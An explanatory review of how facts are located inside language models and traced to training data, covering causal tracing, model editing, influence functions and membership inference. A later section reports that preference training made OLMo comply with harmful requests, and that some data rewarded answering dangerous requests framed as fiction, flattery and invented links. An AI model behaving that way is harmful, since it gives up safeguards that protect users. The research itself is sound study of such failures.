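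To examine the enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the subject's representation into a ranking of words, with the calculation that turns the last layer's output into a prediction. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were associated with the subject, judging by Wikipedia text about it. Feed-forward layers supplied most of these associations.

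Attention heads extracted the attribute in about 70% of the predictions. Their parameters often contained the link between subject and attribute too, so feed-forward layers are not the only place facts are stored, and attention does more than move them. If this account is right, the model should also be able to use the enriched representation to answer another question about the same subject.

In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the name of a piece of software in one question and recording how the activations halfway through the network changed. They added that change to the activations for a different question that still contained the old name. For example, one question might ask for the program's developer and the other for its programming language. They then checked how closely the second question's answer probabilities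 matched the probabilities produced by changing the name in its text.

In small Qwen and Llama models, the borrowed change made the mismatch 45% and 49% smaller than making no change. It mainly reproduced a shift that both questions shared and didn't reliably reproduce the part specific to each question. The enriched subject is therefore partly reusable, but it doesn't seem to be a complete list of facts from which any question can take its answer.

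### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues used BERT to develop a method for finding individual neurons linked to a fact. The method raises each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and adds up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds. They call the neurons that score highly across several paraphrases of a fact its knowledge neurons. To check these neurons, they suppressed or amplified their activity and measured the effect on the model's recall of the fact.

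In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the scoring step on the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small and came to a different conclusion. Several neurons ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts tested. If neurons stored individual facts, prompts about different subjects, such as Paris and Jupiter, should have had different top neurons. Silencing a prompt's top 20 neurons also raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas removing a stored fact should have lowered it.

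Balogh also tried to transfer facts directly. For five pairs of countries, he copied the activity of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about the other's. None of the five facts transferred, and the probability of the copied capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Balogh calls the transplant experiment underpowered, and five pairs are too few to settle much. The silencing result is stronger, but both experiments covered only the last layer of a small model. By that layer, according to Geva and colleagues, the fact should already have reached the end of the prompt. The results therefore count against knowledge neurons in that layer, but are weak evidence about BERT or earlier layers.

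Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, had more success with neurons for entities. They ran varied prompts about each of 200 well-known people and places, measured how far each neuron's activity z departed from its usual level, and ranked the neurons by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z).

The cell selected for each entity responds strongly and consistently across different prompts about that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these "entity cells" were in the first six of 28 layers. Reversing the activity of Barack Obama's cell and tripling its strength cut a normalized measure of recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The test worked for 131 of the 200 entities.

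Activating an entity's cell could also restore correct answers. Yona and colleagues replaced the entity's name with "X", gave that position the average representation of many entities, and activated the original entity's cell. The right answer then appeared among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably inflates the result, and the effects were weaker in the other six models they tested. Even in Qwen, an entity cell gives access to many facts about one person but isn't the location of any one of them.

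### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, maps how parts of a network work together on one prompt. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers first train a substitute for the feed-forward layers whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove the weak connections. They can test the resulting graph by changing features in the original model.

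In a 2025 experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a prompt that called for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they inserted features for California recorded from a different prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state as a step towards the capital. An influence method might find one document about Dallas and another about Texan government, but it wouldn't show how the model combined them.

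The substitute only approximates the original network, so a graph can leave out part of the computation. Finding a group of neurons that affects an answer doesn't prove that the group carries the fact. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested 12 neurons in a small Qwen model as the model chose between two possible answers to questions about capitals. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had for other capital questions changed nothing, so they seemed to help with the task without carrying the identity of any country or capital.

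For each question, the same experiment found between 15 and 306 minimal subsets of neurons that produced half of the full effect. For eight of the ten questions, at least two of these subsets had no neurons in common. A researcher who reported only one subset would have found neurons with a real causal role, but not the only ones.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. ROME, the editing method from the 2022 tracing work, relies on this idea. It treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value v, which represents what the model recalls. To change the fact, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then replaces W with

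Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where k* is the subject's key and C describes which keys usually occur together. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. If k* is (1, 0) and C is the identity matrix, only the first column of W changes, so a subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, compared tracing and editing on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they measured how much probability tracing recovered at a layer and how well ROME worked there. Their score for an edit was

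(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises the probability that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97 / 0.98, or 0.99.

Tracing did not predict where editing would work. The correlation between tracing results and edit scores was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

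ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This can't be the only reason tracing predicted so little, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in any of these tests.

Hase and colleagues offer a defense of causal tracing. Tracing finds where information travels while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing needs a place where a change will alter the output. The two places can differ because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing can therefore still describe how information moves, but the objection does undermine the common practice of confirming a location by editing there and checking that the answer changes.

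Another reply is that tracing works better when averaged over many facts than for individual facts. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the layers with the highest average tracing effects are also good places to edit. Park and Jo found a similar but looser overlap in diffusion models, so they chose their layers by testing edits directly.

Perhaps looking for facts at a finer scale than whole layers would work better. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that edits to selected neurons changed facts more successfully than earlier methods based on causal tracing, and did less damage to similar facts. This is useful for editing models, but it is weaker evidence of where facts are, because Wang and Veitch got equally good edits at random locations.

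An edit may not replace the original fact. Benz and colleagues used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's output for Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. Before the edit, "South", the start of "South Africa", became the top prediction at layer 42, but after the edit "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. If the edit had rewritten the stored fact, the new answer should have become the top prediction at about the same layer as the old one.

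### Could the weights name the source?

Suppose two websites publish identical text about the Space Needle. One model trains on the first site's copy and another on the second's, and everything else is the same. If the web address isn't part of the training text, both models process the same tokens in the same order and receive the same gradients. Apart from hardware noise, they end up with the same parameters, so nobody could tell from the weights which site the text came from.

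Most sources differ in more than their address. The general argument is that, to identify a fact's source, a method would have to measure something about the stored fact that no other collection of documents could have produced. This is hard even for a simple model that stores only the average of its data. The data 2, 4 and 9 give 5, as do 1, 5 and 9, so nobody could work out from the 5 whether the data had included a 4.

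Localization identifies only a layer, a group of neurons or a graph, so it can easily give the same result for models that were trained differently. This is true even though two different collections of web pages would almost never produce identical values for a model's billions of weights. LLaMA and LLaDA came from different developers who used different training methods, yet tracing locates facts in the same part of both networks. The location can also vary even when the source stays the same. Benz and colleagues got different layers for the same fact in the same model by rewording the prompt.

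Editing is a more extreme case, because after a ROME edit a model can place the Space Needle in Paris although no training document contained that claim. In the Musk example, a researcher might suspect from the early appearance of "Germany" that the fact entered the model in an unusual way, but couldn't tell from it who made the edit or what they had read.

The argument still allows some inferences about origin, because some sources leave a mark that few others could have left. The clearest case is a long passage that a model can recite. When Llama 2 reproduces a passage from *Orlando* almost word for word, the best explanation is that its training data included text from the novel. But this evidence is in the model's output, and someone has to compare it with the book. The novel also exists in many copies, and other works quote it, so the passage identifies the original work more reliably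 than the particular document in the training data.

An unusual error can also point to where a model learned a fact. Suppose only one website gives the Space Needle's height as 650 feet (it is 605). A model that repeats this figure under several phrasings probably learned it from that site or from a page that copied it. OLMo's false knowledge cutoff was a clue of this kind, but finding its likely source required a search of the training data.

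Developers can also add a mark deliberately. The invented biographies described earlier included document identifiers, which gave a model trained on them a way to name its sources. Ordinary web text seldom connects a fact to its publisher so directly. A distinctive style might still reveal that a model had trained on legal judgments or forum posts, but many documents share a style, and a fact can lose its original style when the model states it in a few words.

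Activations do carry information about whether an answer came from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. *Context or Knowledge* had models report which of the two an answer came from, then tested what those reports depended on. It took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, one of which stated the fact, and copied the stored activations for the question and answer from one run into the other. This reversed the report every time in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Restoring only a small, specific part of the original activations reduced the reversals to about 1% or none. However, these activations don't distinguish one training document from another.

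### What localization offers without the training text

Localization works on models whose training data has not been released. Most of the experiments above used GPT-2, Llama or Qwen, whose developers released the parameters but not the full training text. Without that text, OLMoTrace can't search for matches and influence methods can't score documents. But localization needs access to the network's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can only reach through a chat window.

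Adding noise to the subject of a prompt can also help show whether the model recalled an answer or guessed it. If noise on the words "Space Needle" leaves the probability of "1962" unchanged, the model was answering from the rest of the prompt. A drop in probability is harder to interpret. If noise on "Astrid Lindgren" makes "Sweden" less likely, the model may have been recalling a fact about her or guessing from the sound of her name, since the noise would disrupt either one.

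Entity cells might help distinguish learned knowledge from a guess based on a name. Suppressing a cell for Lindgren should disrupt what the model has learned about her, while a guess based on her Swedish-sounding name might not be affected. But Yona and colleagues studied popular entities, for which guessing is less of a concern, and their method was reliable in only one model.

The facts that Saynova and colleagues re-examined came from the original tracing work, and many looked answerable from surface cues. Averaging tracing results over these facts combines recall with guessing, and the two may rely on different parts of the network.

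A general detector for made-up answers looks difficult to build. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that the neurons whose activity predicts such answers differ between fields of knowledge. A detector trained on general knowledge could therefore fail on questions about law or computer code.

The third advantage is that researchers can test an explanation by intervening on the model, without retraining it. They can also correct a fact, although the methods are still unreliable. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that China is in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. Park and Jo's edits to LLaDA succeeded 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% when it was four. Preparing the edit for partly completed answers too raised the success rate for four-token answers to 73%.

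If OLMo gave the wrong year for the World's Fair, a successful edit to its weights could fix the answer without anyone finding the web page the error came from. The page would still be in the training text when the institute trained its next model.

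## Can what is found inside a model be traced back to its training data?

If a researcher has found the part of OLMo that produces a wrong date, influence functions offer a way to look for the documents that shaped that part. The standard formula multiplies the gradient of the query's loss, the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the document's loss. Its derivation works just as well if something else replaces the query's loss. Any number f that changes smoothly with the parameters will do, including a measurement taken inside the network:

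score(d) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ).

Here f might be one head's attention to the previous word, or the strength of a concept in the activations. A high score means that, by this estimate, giving the document more weight in training would increase f. (The formula has a minus sign because a helpful document raises f, whereas it lowers a loss.) A high score doesn't mean that the document made a particular answer more likely, because that also depends on how much the answer relies on the part being measured.

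### Documents that build an attention head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the origins of two kinds of attention head. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Space Needle" and "Space" appears again later, the head makes "Needle" more likely. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one.

To measure an induction head, they gave the model a block of random tokens followed by the same block again, and calculated how strongly the head promoted the correct next token. Random tokens keep the model's memory of real text out of the measurement. They also restricted the formula to the head's own parameters, s:

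score(d) = −∇ₛf(θ)ᵀ Ĥₛ⁻¹ ∇ₛL(d, θ),

where Ĥₛ is the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature for those parameters alone. This needs much less computation than scoring documents against the whole network, but it misses any effect that a document has on the head by changing the layers that feed it.

The experiments used the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open models whose training text and order are public, so Chen and colleagues could repeat the original training closely. For each model, they scored every training sample from the period when the head forms, about a million samples for the smallest model. They then retrained with roughly the highest-scoring tenth either removed or duplicated.

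Removing the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen samples had very little effect. As a stricter control, samples that matched the high-scoring ones in features such as repeated word pairs and subject area also had a smaller effect. This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible-looking documents, because the predictions held up when the training data changed.

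The method traced general mechanisms rather than facts. The top samples included XML, LaTeX, computer code, database rows and a string that repeated "Aczg". Such text gives a model plenty of practice at continuing patterns, whatever its subject. Adding high-scoring samples made no clear difference to how well the models recalled facts.

Even this head did not need any particular small set of documents to form. The altered models eventually reached head scores similar to those of the originals, and the head kept developing when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the samples during part of the period when it was forming. High-scoring samples from other points in training also worked. The documents mostly affected how quickly the head formed, so saying they caused it would be too strong.

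Adding artificial text also raised the induction score in all four models, by 10% to 16%. To make this text, a language model extracted patterns from the smallest model's top samples and wrote programs to generate more text like them. In the 160-million-parameter model, text based on the smallest model's top samples raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on its own. A head that forms equally well from generated text doesn't have a specific source in the training data in the way that a fact about the Space Needle might.

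The same formula could in principle trace a fact. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* explains how to apply it to a single feed-forward neuron, with f as the neuron's activity on chosen inputs. The "entity cells" described earlier would be natural candidates. But the cell for Barack Obama is used for many facts about him, so an attempt to trace his birthplace could rank a page about his election above the page the model learned it from.

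A related approach measures how a part of the network would respond to a small shift in the mixture of training data, such as more legal text. *Structural Inference* (2025) calls this response a susceptibility and uses it to separate induction heads from other parts of a transformer with 3 million parameters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) defines it for individual token sequences. *Patterning* (2026) describes the reverse procedure, choosing training data to produce a desired internal structure. These results come from very small models, and they too concern structure more than facts.

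### Documents that strengthen a concept

Loss-based influence can be misleading when a response contains more than what a researcher is studying. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and malicious opinions. Asked about revenge, the model recommended violence, but it also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. The loss covers every word of the response, so documents about those side topics can score highly.

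Their alternative represents the trait as a direction v in the activations of one layer, and sets

f(x) = v · a(x),

where a(x) are the activations for a test input x. The direction could come from a probe, for example, or from comparing responses that show the trait with responses that don't.

For example, a toy model might have one parameter for legal vocabulary and another for malice, each with a curvature of 1. A training step on document A moves the parameters by (2, 0), and a step on document B moves them by (0, 3). The response is mostly legal vocabulary, so its loss falls by 3 for each unit of the legal parameter and by 1 for each unit of the malice parameter. Loss-based influence is therefore 6 for A and 3 for B. If f depends only on malice, the influence on f is 0 for A and 3 for B.

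Something similar happened with the revenge response. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into more interpretable features. The loss-based measure gave the most influence to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. The concept-based measure gave the most to groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of their influence came from the malicious half of the data. Its top score was almost 2,000 times higher, but this means little because the first method measures a change in loss and the second a change in activation.

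Retraining experiments give better evidence than a single response. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half ordinary examples and half bad ones, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and had another language model rate how "evil" its responses were. The concept-based measure did better than loss-based influence on all four datasets. Changing f substantially changed the rankings, which correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets.

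They also derive two simplified versions. If the Hessian is treated as the identity matrix, and a training step is assumed to affect the activations of every text in the same way, the score becomes roughly

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where y is the response in the training data and y′ is the one the model would have given anyway. Dropping y′ leaves v · a(x, y), which only measures how strongly the training example expresses the trait. By this point the method is closer to embedding search than to influence.

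For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, not counting the inverse Hessian, and the two simplified ones took 142 and 57. The simplest sometimes failed when the link between the training data and the trait was indirect, as when wrong answers to arithmetic problems made a model more malicious. But it gave the best result on a real collection of conversations. A model trained on the 5% of examples it rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on everything. Its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100, but the model trained on everything scored only 2.3, so there was very little malice to remove.

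Choosing v is harder for a fact. A direction for "1962" would favour any page about that year, and one for the Space Needle would favour any page about the tower. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) comes closer to this problem, using a method based on gradients of internal representations and testing it on contaminated knowledge. The test uses planted examples because the correct sources aren't known for real training text.

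### Watching recall develop between checkpoints

Another approach is to look inside a series of checkpoints, find when the model first recalls a fact, and inspect the documents it was trained on just before that point. Labels like those that Gottesman and colleagues added to Wikipedia make the last step easy. However, the moment of recall may depend on when the model becomes able to retrieve facts in general.

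Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this with invented biographies and a model with 44 million parameters outside its embeddings. Learning had three phases:

1. The model quickly learned which birthplaces, employers and other attributes were common overall.
2. Its performance then stayed level, with almost no knowledge of individual people. With more people in the data, this plateau lasted longer.
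3. It began to connect individual people with their attributes.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed to connect a name with an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a new model from scratch but replacing its attention patterns with ones from a saved checkpoint of the original run. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

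Matching recall to recent documents can miss the earlier training that made the recall possible. Suppose a model processes the same biography once during the plateau and once soon after it. Recall appears after the second reading, so it would be traced to the second copy. But the model could learn from that copy only because thousands of biographies of other people had trained its attention. The effect should matter less for a fact that a large model learns late in pretraining, when it can already recall many others. However, *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) found a similar sequence when already trained models learned new facts, in which circuits formed and then settled.

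The moment of learning may not be unique either. *LensLapse* (2026) followed single facts through 38 Pythia checkpoints, up to step 143,000. The table shows when the right answer first became the model's top prediction:

| Model | "Tokyo", for the capital of Japan | "Paris", for the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | Step 72,000 | Never |
| 70 million parameters | Step 8,000 | Never |
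| 160 million parameters | Step 32,000 | Step 32,000, then lost |

By the end of training, "Paris" had fallen to third place in the largest of these models. A document that helped the model reach the right answer at step 32,000 may therefore have no visible effect on the finished model. When a fact emerges can also depend on the task used to test for it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses 105 Olmo 3 checkpoints to track when each fact emerges on several tasks.

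Larger models train on far too much text between checkpoints for timing alone to identify a source. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced 160 facts, including which city the Space Needle is in, through 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. Their checkpoints were 5,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens, apart. Even the closest available checkpoints are 500 steps, or 2 billion tokens, apart.

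The parts involved in recall changed as well. Hakimi and colleagues labelled attention heads by whether they contributed broadly or only to particular answers. Heads that served particular answers changed the most, with an overlap of only 0.2 between the final model and the checkpoint before it (1 would mean identical sets). These were about 450,000 training steps apart, at around step 650,000 and step 200,000, so the low overlap does not necessarily mean rapid turnover. Feed-forward layers looked more stable, perhaps because the team counted each layer as a single unit and could have missed changes among its neurons.

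How often a fact appears in the training data is a simpler explanation for why a model knows it than a single decisive document. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in the training data with how reliably a model recalled them. The correlation was weak after 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, but 0.95 after 30,000 and 0.93 after 400,000. This fits gradual learning over many exposures better than learning at a single moment.

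Influence scores also change during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign when a model enters a new stage of learning, and they report such changes in language models. A document that helped an attention head form could therefore be scored as harmful to that head at the final checkpoint.

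### Tracing unwanted behaviour in OLMo

The most practical results so far concern preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The datasets are small enough, compared with pretraining data, for researchers to alter them and retrain.

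Goodfire, an interpretability company, used Ai2's open data and checkpoints. DPO had made the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model more willing to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes how the team looked for the cause:

1. Collect 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards.
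2. Run both responses through the earlier model, subtract the activations for the refusal from those for the compliant response, and average the differences over all the prompts.
3. For each training pair, subtract the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between the vectors from steps 2 and 3.

In most of the top pairs, a compliant response was marked as preferred and a refusal as rejected. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than removing pairs ranked by a gradient method or a language model judge. Those two methods did better for the smallest removals.

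Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%. The swap is useful for repairing the model but is weaker evidence about the cause, because the swapped pairs teach the model to refuse. The biggest reduction, 84%, came from removing all the data written by four of the 20 language models that produced the responses. This removal relied largely on the dataset's record of which model wrote each response.

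In a second Goodfire project, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted the effects of preference data before training. They used a sparse autoencoder to examine Dolci, Ai2's set of about 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3, and find features more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. They then trained a Llama model on the pairs. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual ones (R² = 0.9), but R² was 0.58 for behaviours limited to particular kinds of prompt. The test prompts came from Dolci, so predictions for unfamiliar prompts could be less accurate.

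Dolci contained some surprises. One group of pairs rewarded the model for writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. A more serious group rewarded it for answering dangerous requests presented as fiction. To counter such lessons, Bhalla and colleagues tried removing examples and also changing the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y),

where r is the original reward for response y to prompt x, s measures how strongly y shows the unwanted trait, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The changed reward was the most consistent way to restore refusals in Llama and Olmo models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, while keeping most of the other gains from DPO.

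The researchers also tested the method on a trait they had planted, so that they knew its cause. After they rewrote 5% of the training responses to mention goblins, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and their interventions greatly reduced this. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the project, also reports less successful cases, including flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions. Of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, only invented web links fell by a statistically significant amount, and the model still produced some.

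Examples in the last training stage that closely match a behavior may not be its whole source. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the preference pairs that taught questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model more inclined to write it. They then found a larger group of similar examples in the previous stage's data, so DPO may have strengthened a habit the model already had.

Rosser and Lee found this problem more broadly in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They ranked OLMo's fine-tuning examples with several attribution methods, but removing the top examples made little difference to most of the behaviours they tested, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Such habits are probably spread across so much of the data that removing the clearest examples leaves many others.

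Ai2 (2026) describes the Goodfire work as tracing a loss of safeguards to individual preference examples. The activations do rank individual examples, but the retraining tested thousands at once, so it supports a claim about the group. The work also studied compliance with harmful requests, which many examples can teach in the same way. A researcher tracing a fact about one tower would have far fewer examples to work with.

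### Does the chosen part carry the fact?

Combining the two kinds of method also combines their errors. An influence score for an internal part still relies on approximate curvature and a model that may not have converged, and restricting the score to one attention head leaves out indirect effects. Even a perfect score would show only how that part developed, so if the part doesn't carry the fact, the highest-scoring documents don't show where the fact came from.

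*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) gives the main reason for doubt in its title. Suppose OLMo can retrieve "1962" through either of two groups of neurons, and one web page strengthened the first group while another page strengthened the second. A researcher who traced only the first group would miss the second page. Removing the first page and retraining might weaken that group without changing the answer.

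In the 160-million-parameter model in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, altering the training data weakened some induction heads and strengthened others, possibly because their function shifted from some heads to others. Studying just one head would have exaggerated the data's effect on the model's ability to continue patterns.

A convincing test for facts would therefore have to measure both the part of the model being traced and the model's answer. A researcher could choose neurons whose suppression removes the Space Needle fact but leaves similar facts alone, rank documents by their influence on those neurons, then retrain the model without the top documents. As controls, the researcher could retrain it without the same number of random documents, and again without BM25's top results. To count as fact tracing, the method would have to change the neurons and also stop the model from answering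 "1962" under several phrasings, more often than either control did.

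## What can be established when the training data is secret?

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain OLMo with a suspect page left out of the training data, but nobody outside Amazon can do that for Nova Pro. The table shows what an outsider needs to use each kind of method.

| Method | Training text | Weights | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and ranked search | Yes | No | A search index |
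| Provenance annotation | Yes | No | Tools to label the text |
| Removal and retraining | Yes | No | The training recipe; a checkpoint if only part of the run is repeated |
| Influence methods | Yes | Yes | Several checkpoints for methods such as TracIn |
| Influence methods on a stand-in model | Yes | No | The type of network |
| Localization | No | Yes | None |
| Membership inference | Only the text in question | No | Usually token probabilities |
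| Long verbatim reproduction | Only the text in question | No | Ability to send prompts |
| Asking the model for its source | No | No | Ability to send prompts |

OLMo and Pythia meet every requirement in the table. Llama and Qwen come with weights, but their developers have not released the training data, its order or the intermediate checkpoints (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *CheckMIABench*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private too, so outsiders can do little more than send prompts and read the answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

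Losing access to the training text is the bigger problem. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) excludes this case because attribution assigns credit to particular training examples, and without the text there are no examples to score. An outsider who has a particular document can still ask whether the model trained on it.

### Was this text in the training data?

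Membership inference tries to answer that question from the model's behaviour. The basic test calculates the model's loss on a document d and predicts that the document was in the training data if

L(d) < τ,

where τ is a chosen threshold. Training lowers the loss on the documents a model processes, so a low loss is a sign of membership. But a page full of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Some models also don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate a loss, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes.

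A stronger test allows for how predictable the document is. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, trains many reference models on random halves of a collection, so that about half of them process the document and half don't. It then compares how well each group explains the loss ℓ of the model under investigation:

Λ = p(ℓ | trained with d) / p(ℓ | trained without d).

Suppose a page about the Space Needle has a loss of 2.1. Its average loss is 2.0 in reference models trained with the page and 2.3 in those trained without it, and the standard deviation is 0.1 in both groups. If the losses follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio Λ is e^(−0.5) / e^(−2), or about 4.5, so the observed loss is about 4.5 times as likely if the page was in the training data as if it was not.

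Many of the tests behind the promising early results for large language models were flawed. In the WikiMIA benchmark, the training documents were Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the other documents were pages from after the start of 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the two groups could be separated without using the language model. The best published attack identified 43.2% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. At the same error rate, a simple classifier that used only the words on each page identified 94.7%. Just checking whether a page mentioned a date in 2023 or later also beat the published attack.

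The same weakness affected all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined, including some whose creators had tried to remove it. One dataset compared research articles from February 2023 with articles from March. The March articles were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a term from a conference with a March deadline. The attacks may have detected something real in the models, but results on these datasets can't show whether they did.

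Wang and colleagues found a cleaner comparison. Pythia's developers shuffled the training text, so text processed before a given checkpoint differs only by chance from text processed after it. Wang and colleagues tested the models at step 97,000, using earlier text as members and later text as non-members. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

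None of six published attacks did significantly better than guessing on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013. The experiment could therefore have missed a very small advantage, but not one large enough to be useful for checking a single page.

Those six attacks don't require training many reference models. To find out how well an attack could work with them, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000, with up to a billion parameters each. When models trained on each document once, as is common in large training runs, LiRA's AUC was 0.699 at best and 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made membership easier to detect. The AUC for a model with 44 million parameters rose from 0.620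 to 0.744 when the model trained twice on half as much text.

Given one text that was in the training data and one that was not, a test with an AUC of 0.7 still ranks the wrong one as more likely to have been included three times in ten. Someone investigating Gemini could not achieve even that score, because they would have to train dozens of similar models on similar text.

Outsiders have better prospects when they test for fine-tuning data or for whole datasets. Membership tests work much better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). Single documents give only a weak signal, so researchers can also combine signals from many documents to test whether a whole dataset was in training, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

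An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations between the average scores of members and non-members. With 1,000 independent documents in each group, that gap is about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A newspaper could therefore get evidence about whether its archive as a whole was used for training, even if it learned almost nothing about any one article. Averaging doesn't remove differences in date and topic between the groups, though. If the comparison articles are newer, a larger sample makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

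Even a perfect membership test would establish only exposure, not that a page taught the model the fact.

### Long verbatim reproduction

A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word almost certainly trained on a copy of it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum length as 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. Length matters because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, its chance of producing the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A high probability for the whole passage is therefore hard to explain unless the model has memorized it or the passage is very predictable, such as a sequence of numbers.

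Shorter matches are much weaker evidence. Cooper criticizes a study that reported that fine-tuned models reproduced as much as 85–90% of a book. The study counted matches as short as five words and pooled them from 100 outputs for each excerpt. Its prompts were detailed summaries, which could have included or hinted at phrases from the book. The study also found some passages hundreds of words long, which Cooper accepts as genuine. Cooper published the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the study in copyright lawsuits.

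How much models memorize varies widely by model and by book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel.

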